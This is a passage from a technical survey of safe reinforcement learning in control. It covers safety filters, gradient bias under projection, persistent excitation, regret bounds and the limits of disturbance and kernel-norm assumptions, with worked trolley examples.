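Any proposal from 0.2 to 0.5 moves the trolley by 0.2. Suppose the best input is 0.1, but the learner's policy proposes 0.4. A slightly smaller proposal would not change the cost, so the estimated slope is zero, and a learner that follows it keeps proposing 0.4. If the learner records the applied input instead of the proposal, it can estimate the slope of the cost at 0.2. But the derivative of the applied input with respect to the proposal is zero, so the policy still does not change. With several inputs, learning stalls only in the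 directions that the limit blocks.

Random exploration helps if it sometimes produces a proposal below 0.2. An inaccurate cost estimate can also help by accident, because its slope may not be exactly zero. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for the correction to the cost:

$$c(x,u)+w\,\|q-u\|^2.$$

When the policy proposes 0.4, the penalty has a slope of $0.4w$, which moves the policy down towards 0.2. From there, the ordinary cost can move it to 0.1. Wabersich and Zeilinger also use such a penalty to speed up learning.

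Markgraf and colleagues note that the penalty changes the learner's objective. The lowest achievable cost stays the same, because the learner can always avoid the penalty by proposing the corrected input itself. But a learner that adds random noise to its proposals is penalized for every one that crosses the limit, so it may stay further from the limit than would be best.

### Biased gradients and how to correct them

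The filter can also make the learner change its policy in the wrong direction. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derive the correct gradient for a policy without randomness:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x)\;M(x)\;\nabla_uA(x,u)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost, and $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters. The advantage $A$ is the extra cost of an input compared with the policy's own choice. The matrix $M$ removes the directions that the active limits block. A learner that ignores the filter leaves $M$ out.

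Suppose a drone is at its minimum distance from a wall, and raising one policy parameter increases its proposed speeds towards the wall and along it by one unit each. The extra speed towards the wall would lower the cost by 3, and the extra speed along it raises the cost by 1. Without $M$, the learner calculates that raising the parameter lowers the cost by 2. But the filter cancels the movement towards the wall, so the cost rises by 1.

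For a random policy, Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(q\,|\,x)\;A(x,u)\big].$$

The learner computes the probability of its original proposal $q$ and the advantage of the applied input $u$. Suppose the trolley's proposals at 0.7 follow a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The filter then applies exactly 0.2 half the time, so the applied inputs have no ordinary probability density at that value. Using $u$ for both could also cause the bias described earlier for exploration cut off at a limit. The corrected formula also holds for filters based on robust MPC, provided any additional planning cost does not depend on the policy's parameters.

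In Q-learning, the learner can avoid the problem by minimising its cost estimate $Q$ over the safe inputs, instead of finding the overall minimum and then correcting it. Suppose two motors share a power supply, so that their inputs may add up to at most 1, and

$$Q(u)=(u_1-1)^2+9(u_2-1)^2.$$

The overall minimum is at $(1,1)$. The nearest safe point to it is $(0.5,0.5)$, with a cost of 2.5, but the best safe point is $(0.1,0.9)$, with a cost of 0.9. The overall minimum also may not be meaningful, because a learner that has never applied unsafe inputs has no data on their cost.

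### What a perfect filter guarantees

These problems concern how a learner reaches a good policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, show that a sufficiently permissive filter does not make the best safe policy unattainable. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of permitted states in which some policy can keep the system forever. An action is safe if every possible next state is also in $\Omega^*$. For each state $x$ in $\Omega^*$, let $\mathbb{A}(x)$ be the set of safe actions. A *perfect* or least restrictive filter $\varphi$ then satisfies

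$$\varphi(x,q)\in\mathbb{A}(x)\;\text{ for every }q,\qquad \varphi(x,q)=q\;\text{ if }q\in\mathbb{A}(x).$$

"Most permissive" means that the filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of $\Omega^*$. The replacement can be any safe action and does not have to be the one nearest to the original.

The theorem assumes that every run starts in $\Omega^*$, that costs are bounded, and that the system, the costs and the filter do not change over time. It has three parts:

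- The system stays in $\Omega^*$ throughout training, whatever the learner proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place.
- If a policy's cost is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible with the filter, then running it through the same filter gives a cost within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

The last part holds because the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and turns every other policy into a safe one, so the lowest cost with the filter is the lowest cost of any safe policy. In Koller and colleagues' example, a learner trained with the filter observes that proposing $-1$ leaves the system at 0, while proposing 1 brings a lower cost. If it tries both often enough, it learns to move to 1. The system gets stuck only if the learner chooses its action as if there were no filter.

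The theorem shows that filtering need not limit final performance, but it does not guarantee that a particular learner will reach the best performance. For example, the trolley policy that keeps proposing 0.4 is safe but never finds the better input. The theorem also gives no bound on training time. The filter has to stay in place after training because the learned policy may still propose unsafe actions.

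### Whether an MPC filter is permissive enough

An MPC filter with a finite horizon is generally not perfect, because it rejects safe actions if it can't find a plan back to the terminal set within its horizon. Wabersich and Zeilinger describe their filter as an approximation of the largest safe set. For the trolley, suppose the terminal set is $|x|\le0.2$ and the filter uses the tube with $K=0.5$. The planned next position can then be at most 0.1 from the centre with a one-step horizon, 0.5 with two steps and 0.9 with three. The true limit for a wind of up to 0.1 is also 0.9, so the three-step filter is perfect in this simple case.

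If the lowest cost is at 0.9, a learner with the two-step filter can at best aim for 0.5. The theorem's argument still works for a fixed filter of this kind, but it shows only that the learner can match the best policy the filter allows. Tighter constraints and the restriction to trusted regions further reduce the set of allowed policies.

The shrinking horizon also conflicts with the assumption of an unchanging filter. The same proposal in the same state can lead to different inputs, depending on how many steps ago the filter last found a full plan. Adding that count to the learner's state would solve the problem. Updates to the filter's model during training are harder to accommodate, because each one changes the environment in which the learner must converge. Oh and colleagues' theorem does not cover such updates, although they are how a cautious filter becomes more permissive.

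## What can be proved about how much the system will learn

The safety theorems described so far don't guarantee that the system learns anything, since a controller that keeps the trolley near the middle of the rail forever also meets every constraint. Other theorems bound how quickly a safe controller can learn. The strongest ones for linear systems deal with a few unknown parameters, and the strongest ones for nonlinear systems rely on a Gaussian process (GP).

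### A parameter interval in two steps

Take again the trolley whose motor has an unknown strength $b$ between 0.8 and 1.2:

$$x^+=x+bu+w,\qquad |w|\le 0.1.$$

With set-membership identification, two measurements shrink this interval as follows:

1. An input of 0.5 moves the trolley by 0.57. The motor contributed between 0.47 and 0.67, so $b$ is between 0.94 and 1.34. Together with the initial interval, this leaves 0.94 to 1.2.
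2. An input of $-0.5$ then moves it by $-0.44$. The motor contributed between $-0.54$ and $-0.34$, so $b$ is between 0.68 and 1.08. This leaves 0.94 to 1.08.

The interval's width has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.14. At $x=0.5$, the largest input that is safe for every remaining $b$ has risen from 0.33 to 0.37.

The true strength in this example is 1, and the gusts were 0.07 and 0.06. With the same gusts but inputs of 0.1 and $-0.1$, the two measurements would have given intervals of 0.7 to 2.7 and $-0.6$ to 1.4, so neither would have ruled out any value between 0.8 and 1.2.

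### Persistent excitation

Large inputs are not always enough to identify several unknown parameters. Suppose the rail may also sag or bulge slightly, which pulls the trolley towards the middle or pushes it away in proportion to its position. The model becomes $x^+=ax+bu+w$, with both $a$ and $b$ unknown. If the controller always applies $u=-0.5x$, the next state is $(a-0.5b)x+w$, so the data depend on $a$ and $b$ only through $a-0.5b$. The pairs $(a,b)=(1,1)$ and $(1.1,1.2)$ both give 0.5, so they cannot be distinguished however much data is collected with this controller.

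*Persistent excitation* rules this out. Let the matrix $D_t$ describe how much each parameter affects the next state, which for the trolley is $D_t=(x_t,u_t)$. The inputs are persistently exciting if, for some window length $N$ and some $\beta>0$,

$$\sum_{t=t_0}^{t_0+N-1}D_t^{\top}D_t\succeq\beta I\quad\text{for every }t_0.$$

In other words, if the parameters change by a vector of length 1, in any direction, the squared changes in the predictions add up to at least $\beta$ in every window. With $u=-0.5x$, increasing $a$ by 0.5 and $b$ by 1 leaves every prediction the same, so the largest possible $\beta$ is zero.

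Lu and colleagues, whose robust adaptive MPC discards parameter values that contradict the data, prove how fast this happens under persistent excitation. Let $\theta$ be a wrong parameter vector at a distance of at least $r$ from the true one. The probability that it survives $t$ steps is at most

$$\Big[1-p\big(r\sqrt{\beta/N}\big)\Big]^{\lfloor t/N\rfloor}.$$

Here $p(s)$ is a lower bound on the probability that a disturbance falls within $s$ of any given point on the edge of $\mathbb{W}$. Disturbances near the edge are the informative ones, because a wrong parameter would need a disturbance outside $\mathbb{W}$ to explain the resulting data.

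In the trolley example, if only $b$ is unknown and the wind is uniformly distributed between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, inputs of $\pm0.5$ rule out wrong values quickly. A value of $b$ that is wrong by 0.05 has at most an 87.5% chance of staying in the parameter set at each step, and at most a 7% chance of staying in it for 20 steps. With inputs of $\pm0.1$, this bound takes about 105 steps to fall to 7%. Lu and colleagues also prove that the parameter set shrinks to the true value with probability 1, even if the program stores only an outer approximation with a fixed number of sides.

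These results require the wind to come arbitrarily close to its assumed bound. If the engineer cautiously assumes too large a bound, the learner can never rule out some wrong values of $b$. For example, if the assumed bound is 0.12 but the wind never exceeds 0.1, values within 0.04 of the true one remain with inputs of $\pm0.5$, and values within 0.2 remain with inputs of $\pm0.1$. If the assumed bound is too small, the learner may discard the true value.

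### Rewarding informative inputs

A planner could simply require a certain $\beta$, but this makes the problem nonconvex. For a single input, the condition is $u^2\ge\beta$, which 0.3 and $-0.3$ may satisfy while their average, zero, does not. Lu and colleagues replace the square with a linear lower bound around the input $\hat u$ from a reference plan, usually the previous one:

$$u^2\ge 2\hat u u-\hat u^2.$$

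If $\hat u=0.3$, an input of 0.4 counts as 0.15 instead of the true 0.16. The approximation never overstates the excitation. Near $\hat u=0$, however, it is almost flat, so if the planner has been idle, starting to move increases the approximate excitation very little.

A fixed $\beta$ is hard to choose in advance. If it is too small, learning is slow, and if it is too large, the planner may find no plan that also meets the safety constraints. Lu and colleagues therefore let the planner choose $\beta$ and subtract a reward $\gamma\beta$ from the cost, where the weight $\gamma$ sets the value of information. This reward cannot make the planning problem infeasible. In their simulated example, the parameter set shrank to 16.6% of its original size after 100 steps with the reward, compared with 18.3% without it.

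The reward doesn't guarantee persistent excitation in the real system. The controller applies only the first input of each plan, so it may keep postponing the informative inputs. The convergence theorem assumes persistent excitation, but the safety constraints may prevent it.

### Exploring only where it lowers the cost

Learning every parameter equally well can be wasteful. Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020), in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, reward information only through its effect on the worst-case cost. For each candidate input, their planner does the following:

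1. It predicts the next measurement from the current parameter estimate, without a disturbance.
2. It works out which parameters this measurement would rule out.
3. It computes a second, narrower tube for the remaining parameters and uses it to calculate the worst-case cost of the first few planned steps.

Suppose $b$ is between 0.5 and 1.5, with an estimate of 1. The planner predicts that an input of 0.25 would narrow the interval to between 0.6 and 1.4, and that an input of 0.5 would narrow it to between 0.8 and 1.2. It chooses the larger input if the narrower tube lowers the worst-case cost by more than the input adds. The safety constraints still use the wide tube, computed for all parameters consistent with the real data, so a wrong prediction of how much the interval will narrow cannot cause a violation.

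In the simulated test system, the effect of one of the two inputs was very uncertain. A planner that ignored the value of information hardly used this input and so learned little about it. The exploring planner used it more and reduced the total cost by 25%, or by 30% with a longer second tube. With the shorter tube, the final parameter set was about as large as without exploration, but narrower in the parameter that mattered. The average optimisation took about 0.9 to 1 second with exploration, compared with 0.04 seconds without it. Parsi and colleagues prove recursive feasibility and robust constraint satisfaction, but they do not prove how fast the parameter set shrinks.

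### How many steps a safe experiment takes

Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018) give a finite-time guarantee for linear systems in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*. The constrained linear quadratic regulator problem is to control a linear system with a quadratic cost under limits on the state and input. Their method adds bounded random noise to the inputs of a safe feedback controller, fits a model to the data and then computes a better controller. It needs rough initial estimates of $A$ and $B$ with known error bounds, because no safety guarantee would be possible without them.

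Dean and colleagues design the whole response of the system in advance instead of planning at every step. They describe it by matrices $\Phi_x(t)$ and $\Phi_u(t)$, which give the effect of a disturbance on the state and the input $t$ steps later. The constraints are linear in these matrices, so a convex optimisation can find a safe controller without a terminal set. Errors in the model act like larger disturbances. If their effect relative to the disturbances is at most $\tau<1$, the margin for disturbances has to grow by a factor of up to $1/(1-\tau)$, which is an increase of about 11% for $\tau=0.1$.

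The trolley with unknown $a$ and $b$ shows what such an experiment costs. Suppose the controller applies $-0.5x$ plus a uniform random input between $-e$ and $e$, and both parameters are in fact 1. Wind and noise together can push the trolley up to $(0.1+e)/0.5$ from the middle. After $T$ steps, the least-squares estimate of $b$ has a typical error of about $0.1/(e\sqrt T)$. Ignoring the extra margin for the unknown parameters, this gives:

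| Largest random input $e$ | Largest distance from the middle | Steps for a typical error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.25 | 160,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 2,500 |

The last row uses the motor's full range of 0.5. If the trolley has to stay within a distance $\ell$ of the middle, the required number of steps is

$$T\approx\frac{400}{(\ell-0.2)^2}.$$

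Halving the permitted distance from 0.6 to 0.3 makes the experiment 16 times as long. At 0.2, the wind alone uses up the whole permitted range, leaving no room for random inputs, so this controller never learns $b$.

Dean and colleagues combine a statistical bound on the estimation error with a bound on the final controller's cost to calculate how many measurements are enough for a chosen level of performance. The extra cost relative to the best controller depends on how uncertain $A$ and $B$ remain, and on how much the best controller's cost would rise under slightly tighter constraints. If the best controller operates right at a limit, even a small remaining error can increase the cost substantially.

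Their controller improves only after the experiment ends. Later methods update the controller during the run, and their theorems bound the *regret*, the total extra cost compared with the best linear controller that knows the system and obeys the same constraints. The method in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) meets the constraints for every disturbance in the set, and its regret grows at most like $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Without constraints, the best possible rate is $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, these rates give an average extra cost per step of 0.01 and 0.001 after a million steps.

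Two papers prove $\sqrt T$ regret bounds with constraints. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) covers only systems with one state variable and one input. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) allows any number of both, but only requires each constraint to hold with probability $1-\delta$ at each step, not over the whole run. Its algorithm first computes the policy that would be best under the most favourable plausible model. It then mixes this policy with a known safe one, using as much of the optimistic policy as it can while still verifying the constraints. When this paper appeared, it was an open question whether $\sqrt T$ regret is compatible with a worst-case guarantee in several dimensions.

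### Guaranteed exploration of an unknown constraint

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) presents SageMPC, which solves a different learning problem from SafeMPC. The system is nonlinear with known dynamics, and the learner has to find out which states are safe. For example, a robot may have a model of its own motion but no map of the obstacles. A state $x$ is safe if $q(x)\ge0$, where $q$ is an unknown function that the robot can measure only at the states it visits, and with noise.

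A GP provides a lower bound $l_n(x)$ and an upper bound $u_n(x)$ on $q$ after $n$ measurements. The basic algorithm starts in a known safe set and repeats the following:

1. It looks for a state where $u_n-l_n$ is at least a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$. The robot must be able to get there and back to the safe set within a fixed time $T$, using only states with $l_n\ge0$.
2. The robot goes there, takes a measurement and returns.
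3. The algorithm updates the GP. It stops when no such state is left.

*Guaranteed exploration* means that when the algorithm stops, the robot has a known safe round trip to every state that it could visit on a round trip of duration at most $T$ with $q\ge\varepsilon$ throughout. The proof is by contradiction. If the algorithm had missed such a state, the route to it would leave the region known to be safe, and $l_n=0$ at the edge of that region. Since $q\ge\varepsilon$ along the route, $u_n\ge\varepsilon$ there. The gap between the bounds would then be at least $\varepsilon$, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

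This argument only works if the robot can get arbitrarily close to the edge and return. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can turn in only one direction, so by the time it is close enough to detect an obstacle, it can no longer avoid hitting it. Cars, drones and wheeled robots typically meet the condition. Even when the condition is met, the robot never explores a safe area that it could reach only by crossing an unsafe one.

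The number of measurements is finite because each one reduces the uncertainty by a minimum amount. If $n$ measurements all have a gap of at least $\varepsilon$, the squares of the gaps add up to at least $n\varepsilon^2$. This sum cannot exceed $C\beta_n^2\gamma_n$, where $\beta_n$ is the multiplier in the GP's confidence band and $\gamma_n$ the information capacity. Hence

$$\frac{n}{\beta_n^2\gamma_n}\le\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad C=\frac{8}{\ln(1+1/\sigma^2)},$$

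where $\sigma$ describes the measurement noise. If $\beta_n^2\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, as it does for common kernels under suitable conditions, only finitely many $n$ satisfy this inequality. Let $n^*$ be the largest. The robot may also need up to a time $T_c$ to move within the safe set before each trip, so exploration ends after at most $n^*(T+T_c)$.

This can still be a long time. With $\sigma=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta_n^2\gamma_n$ fixed at 100 for simplicity, the bound is about 17,300 measurements, which would take three days at 15 seconds per trip. Halving $\varepsilon$ would require at least four times as many measurements.

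SageMPC keeps the bound but usually needs less time. It plans the next trip from wherever the robot is, and returns to the safe set only if it finds no sufficiently informative state within reach. If the robot has a destination, SageMPC explores only what it needs to. It picks the best destination that might still be safe and takes measurements as close to it as possible. It stops when a destination known to be safe is at least as good as that one.

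### Learning unknown dynamics

When the dynamics are unknown, a plan can't guarantee that the machine will reach the state chosen for a measurement. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) shows that the system can still learn. In its method, a plan must be safe under every model that is consistent with the data, but it has to reach an informative state under only one of them.

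Suppose the trolley has little data near 0.8, and one plausible model predicts that a certain plan will take it there. If the trolley reaches 0.8, it collects data there. If it ends up at 0.7 instead, the model was wrong somewhere along the path, and the error also provides information about how the trolley moves.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that the system learns its dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time, provided the tolerance is no smaller than a level set by the noise. They also prove that it meets the constraints throughout with high probability. The system never has to return to a fixed starting state. A second version of the algorithm learns only as much as it needs for nearly optimal performance. They also derive a lower bound on the number of measurements any algorithm needs. For the squared-exponential kernel, their algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors,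 so the long learning times are mostly due to the problem rather than the algorithm.

The theorem covers only policies that the learner can reach by gradually changing a policy already known to be safe. For example, a drone may be able to fly around an obstacle on either side. If every policy in between leads to a collision, a learner that starts on the left cannot safely discover the route on the right.

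### Information as a constraint

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result for policies that run for a whole episode without replanning. Many methods add a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, including a 2026 method by Wendl and colleagues, *Safe exploration via policy priors*, whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. But a large bonus can make the learner explore irrelevant regions, and a small one may not make it explore enough. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead requires a minimum amount of information. In each episode, it solves

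$$\max_\pi\;R(\pi,\mu_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi,f^i)\le\bar c-\Delta\;\text{ for }i=1,\dots,M,\qquad I_n(\pi,\mu_n)\ge\bar\iota_n.$$

Here $R$ is the expected reward under the GP's mean prediction $\mu_n$, and $C$ is the expected safety cost under each of $M$ sampled models $f^i$, with a limit of $\bar c$ and a margin of $\Delta$. The last condition requires the model's uncertainty, summed along the predicted trajectory, to be at least $\bar\iota_n$. If the policy with the highest reward is informative enough, this condition has no effect. If no safe policy satisfies it, the model is accurate enough for all safe policies, and learning stops.

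With probability at least $1-2\delta$, this happens within a finite number of episodes. The bound is the smallest $\bar n$ with

$$\bar n\ge C_0\,\frac{\gamma_{\bar nT}^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $T$ is now the number of steps per episode and $C_0$ depends on the problem. The final policy's expected reward is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best that a policy can achieve if it meets the safety limit with a small margin and the learner can reach it through safe changes.

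The safety guarantee is much weaker than those of SageMPC and the 2025 method, because it limits only the expected cost of each episode.

As with the sampled reachable sets described earlier, at least one sampled model has to be within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics. For a system with $d$ state variables, the theorem asks for

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}$$

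samples, where $B$ bounds the norm of the model error and $\phi$ is the exponent $\phi(\varepsilon)$ from that method, evaluated at $\zeta$. For $d=4$, $B=2$, $\phi=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 1.5 billion. A fifth state variable would multiply the number by about 150.

Even $\phi=3$ is optimistic. The margin has to be $\Delta=\zeta\sqrt d\,T^2C_{\max}/\sigma_w$, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the process noise. With $T=100$ steps, $C_{\max}=1$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, keeping $\Delta$ at 1 requires $\zeta=0.000005$. Unless the model is very accurate before learning starts, hardly any random function stays that close to zero, so $\phi$ would be far larger than 3.

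*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that far fewer samples suffice in practice. Its experiments used 30 with GPs and 5 with neural networks. In the example above, the theorem guarantees only about a 6 in 100 million chance that one of 30 samples is close enough. The experiments also used a hand-tuned information threshold because the theoretical one is difficult to estimate. As a result, neither the safety theorem nor the bound on the number of episodes covers the version tested.

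## What no guarantee can cover

The safety proofs for robust MPC hold only if the disturbance set, the model and the measurements are right. The learner's data can't confirm all of this, and the proofs don't cover some hazards.

### Past errors and future errors

Without assumptions about the system, no amount of data lets a learner guarantee that a set smaller than the whole state space contains every possible next state. This is the main obstacle, which Zanon and Gros call "Fundamental Limitation 1". In their notation, the learner cannot achieve $\eta(\mathcal{D})=1$.

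They state this without a formal proof, but an example shows why it holds. Suppose the learner has recorded 200 gusts on the trolley, all between $-0.1$ and 0.1. The wind may never exceed 0.1, or one gust in a thousand may have a strength of 0.5. In the second case, there would still be an 82% chance that none of the 200 gusts was a strong one. A longer record could make a rate of one strong gust in a thousand implausible and still leave a rate of one in a million plausible.

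The set can also fail without any storms. Suppose all gusts are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, and the learner uses the range of the first 200 as its disturbance set. The next 200 gusts all stay within this range only if the strongest gust in each direction, out of all 400, came in the first half. The probability of this is

$$\frac{200}{400}\cdot\frac{199}{399}\approx 0.25,$$

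so there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the next 200 gusts falls outside. The figure is about the same for any long record followed by an equally long run. A long record is more reliable for a short run. After 10,000 gusts, the chance that one of the next 200 falls outside the range is about 4%.

A gust outside the set causes a violation only if the trolley is near a limit and the gust pushes it outwards. If the planned next position is 0.3, a gust of 0.2 takes the trolley to 0.5, where it still has a valid plan. But a learner that explores may spend much of its time near the limits, because it has the least data there.

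The usual reply is to assume something about the distribution of the gusts. If they are independent and their distribution never changes, then after recording 200 gusts the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 2.4% of future gusts will fall outside the recorded range. To be equally confident that the next 1,000 gusts have a 99% chance of all staying within the range, the engineer would need to record about 470,000 gusts. Under a stronger assumption, the engineer needs much less data. If the gusts are uniformly distributed up to the same maximum strength in both directions, a bound 2.3% above the strongest of 200 recorded gusts is correct with 99% probability.

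*Learning Robustness with Bounded Failure* (2019) uses disturbance samples to construct sets that contain all possible disturbances with a probability chosen by the user. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Xue, 2026) uses samples to certify that a nonlinear system stays safe for a fixed number of steps with at least a given probability. For the trolley, such methods replace the assumption that the wind never exceeds 0.1 with the assumption that future wind will resemble the recorded wind. An engineer who recorded all 200 gusts on one calm afternoon has little reason to believe either assumption.

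### One gust beyond the bound

At $x=0.7$, the tightened limits for a wind of up to 0.1 allow the trolley an input of 0.2. If the actual gust is 0.2, the next position is

$$0.7+0.2+0.2=1.1,$$

which is beyond the limit of 1. The planner and the motor have both worked as designed, and the only mistake is in $\mathbb{W}$.

For the trolley, this mistake has limited consequences. The planned next position is never above 0.9, so the trolley overshoots its limit by at most the amount by which the gust exceeds the assumed bound. Full power then brings it back within the limits in one step. An engineer could allow for the overshoot by leaving some free rail beyond the stated limit.

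An unstable machine may not recover. Suppose the rail has a hump in the middle, so that the trolley rolls outwards by a fifth of its position in each step:

$$x^+=1.2x+u+w,\qquad |u|\le 0.5,\quad |w|\le 0.1,\quad |x|\le 2.$$

At full power, the motor can just hold the trolley at 2 against a steady gust of 0.1, since $1.2\times2-0.5+0.1=2$. If the planned next position is 1.9 and a gust of 0.2 arrives, the trolley ends up at 2.1. Steady gusts of 0.1 then push it to 2.12, 2.14 and 2.17, even with the motor at full power against them. These later gusts are all within the assumed set, but the guarantee no longer applies after the gust of 0.2.

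Assuming a wind bound of 0.2 from the start would prevent this, but the motor can hold the trolley against a wind that strong only up to a position of 1.5. The engineer would lose a quarter of the range to protect against a gust that may never occur.

### A norm bound that data can refute but not confirm

The confidence band in SafeMPC and related methods relies on the assumed norm bound $B_g$. Measurements can show that this bound is too small, but not that it is large enough. For example, if the trolley's GP has $k(a,a)=0.01$ and $B_g=1$, and measurements are noise-free, an error of 0.06 at one point implies a norm of at least $0.06/0.1=0.6$, which is consistent with the bound. If the error is $-0.06$ at a second point whose covariance with the first is 0.005, the norm must be at least 1.2, so the assumed bound was too small.

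More data can only raise this lower limit. As *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* explains, interpolation finds the function with the smallest norm that passes through the data. The true function may have further bumps between the measured points.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested what happens when the band is too narrow. Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a controller by running the machine with one setting after another. It tries only settings for which the GP's lower bound on performance is above a safety threshold. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt, a popular algorithm of this kind, 10,000 times on a randomly generated function:

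| Confidence band | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed $\beta=2$ | 2,862 |
| Theoretical $\beta$ with the true norm | 0 |
| Theoretical $\beta$ with a norm bound of 2.5, which was too small | 1,338 |

Both theoretical versions used $\delta=0.01$, so with a correct norm bound, their guarantee would allow about 100 unsafe runs. In a separate test on 100 random functions, the function left the $\beta=2$ band at one or more points in an average of 27% of the data sets, though the rate varied widely between functions.

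Fiedler and colleagues write that all implementations of SafeOpt and its variants they know of replaced the theoretical $\beta$ with a heuristic, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4. They count Koller and colleagues' experiments among these. The 29% failure rate doesn't carry over to SafeMPC, because its ellipsoids add further margins, but it is strong evidence against treating $\beta=2$ as a harmless simplification.

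Choosing a valid bound is difficult because the norm has no direct physical meaning. For many kernels it resembles an energy that weights fast oscillations heavily. Fiedler and colleagues found no way to turn realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical bound, except in trivial cases. A very large bound can make the band so wide that exploration stops, and it is unclear what counts as "very large" for a particular machine. The choice of kernel adds another risk, since a function may have a finite norm under one length scale but not another. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still calls it an open problem to find a reliable bound that isn't too conservative.

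### Replacing or estimating the norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, which keeps the GP out of the safety check. It needs a bound $E$ on the measurement noise and a Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest rate at which performance can change with the setting. If a trial at setting $a$ gave the value $y$, a new setting $a'$ is safe when

$$y-E-L\,d(a,a')\ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the settings and $h$ the safety threshold. With $y=0.5$, $E=0.05$, $L=2$ and $h=0.1$, every setting within 0.175 of the old one is safe. The GP only helps choose among the safe settings, so the engineer can tune $\beta$ freely. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty. LoSBO has no proof that it will explore enough, although it performed well in Fiedler and colleagues' tests.

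The same reasoning can bound a model error. Suppose the trolley's learner measures an error of 0.06, the noise is at most 0.02, and the error has a Lipschitz constant of 0.2. At a point 0.1 away from the measurement, the true error must be between 0.02 and 0.10.

Data can't confirm a Lipschitz constant either, because the function may be steeper between the measured points. Estimating the constant on the machine also requires trials that must already be safe. The constant's advantage is that an engineer can judge whether it is plausible. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that it be derived from physics or a detailed simulation, and say that practitioners must judge the assumption case by case.

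Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, keep the norm and try to estimate it. They generate random functions that fit the measurements, compute their norms and choose a bound near the largest. With 64 such functions, the engineer can be 99% confident that the bound has at least a 90% probability of being large enough. But this assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. If the true function has a sharper dip than the random functions usually do, the bound may be too low.

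*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* avoids that assumption by measuring the function on finer and finer grids. Suppose the squared norm of the interpolating function is 0.84, 0.96 and 0.99 as the grid spacing halves each time. The increases shrink by a factor of four, which suggests a limit of 1. The method requires noise-free measurements, safe access to every grid point and a function that is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. These conditions suit a function that a computer can evaluate, such as an MPC law that the engineer wants to approximate, but not a machine whose safe operating region is still unknown.

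Better statistics can still make the band narrower. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight band that holds with certainty when the noise is bounded. This guarantee still assumes that the unknown function belongs to the kernel's function space.

### A safe place to start

*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* points out that without prior knowledge of the dynamics, no first action is safe for every system the learner might be controlling. Suppose the trolley is at 0.95 and the learner doesn't know the strength or even the direction of its motor. If the learner does nothing, a gust of 0.1 may push the trolley past the limit. Any other input will also push it past the limit if the motor is strong enough and happens to push outwards.

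*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that at least one policy is safe under every model that the engineer's prior knowledge allows. That knowledge may come from old data or a simulator. If it comes from a simulator, the engineer also has to bound the difference between the simulator and the real machine.

In experiments, it is easy to overlook how much knowledge this takes. Koller and colleagues gave their planner a deliberately wrong model of a simulated pendulum, with too little mass and no friction. But they computed the backup controller from the true equations and chose the safe set as a conservative approximation of the region where that controller really works. An engineer with only the wrong model would need another way to obtain the controller and the safe set.

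Many machines already have a safe set to start from. A factory may have run the same hand-tuned controller for years, and a trolley with a good brake can stand still. In Prajapat and colleagues' method for learning unknown dynamics, the safe set can grow as data rule out more models, so it can start small. They suggest constructing it from an energy-like function that decreases near the resting point under all the sampled models. But someone still has to supply the first safe set, which is harder for a drone in mid-air than for a trolley.

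### Faults and hazards outside the model

The proofs also depend on an accurate measurement of the state. Suppose the trolley's position sensor has drifted and reads 0.7 when the trolley is at 0.85. The planner applies 0.2, and the trolley reaches 1.05 even without wind. A margin for measurement errors doesn't help if the sensor's error is larger than the margin.

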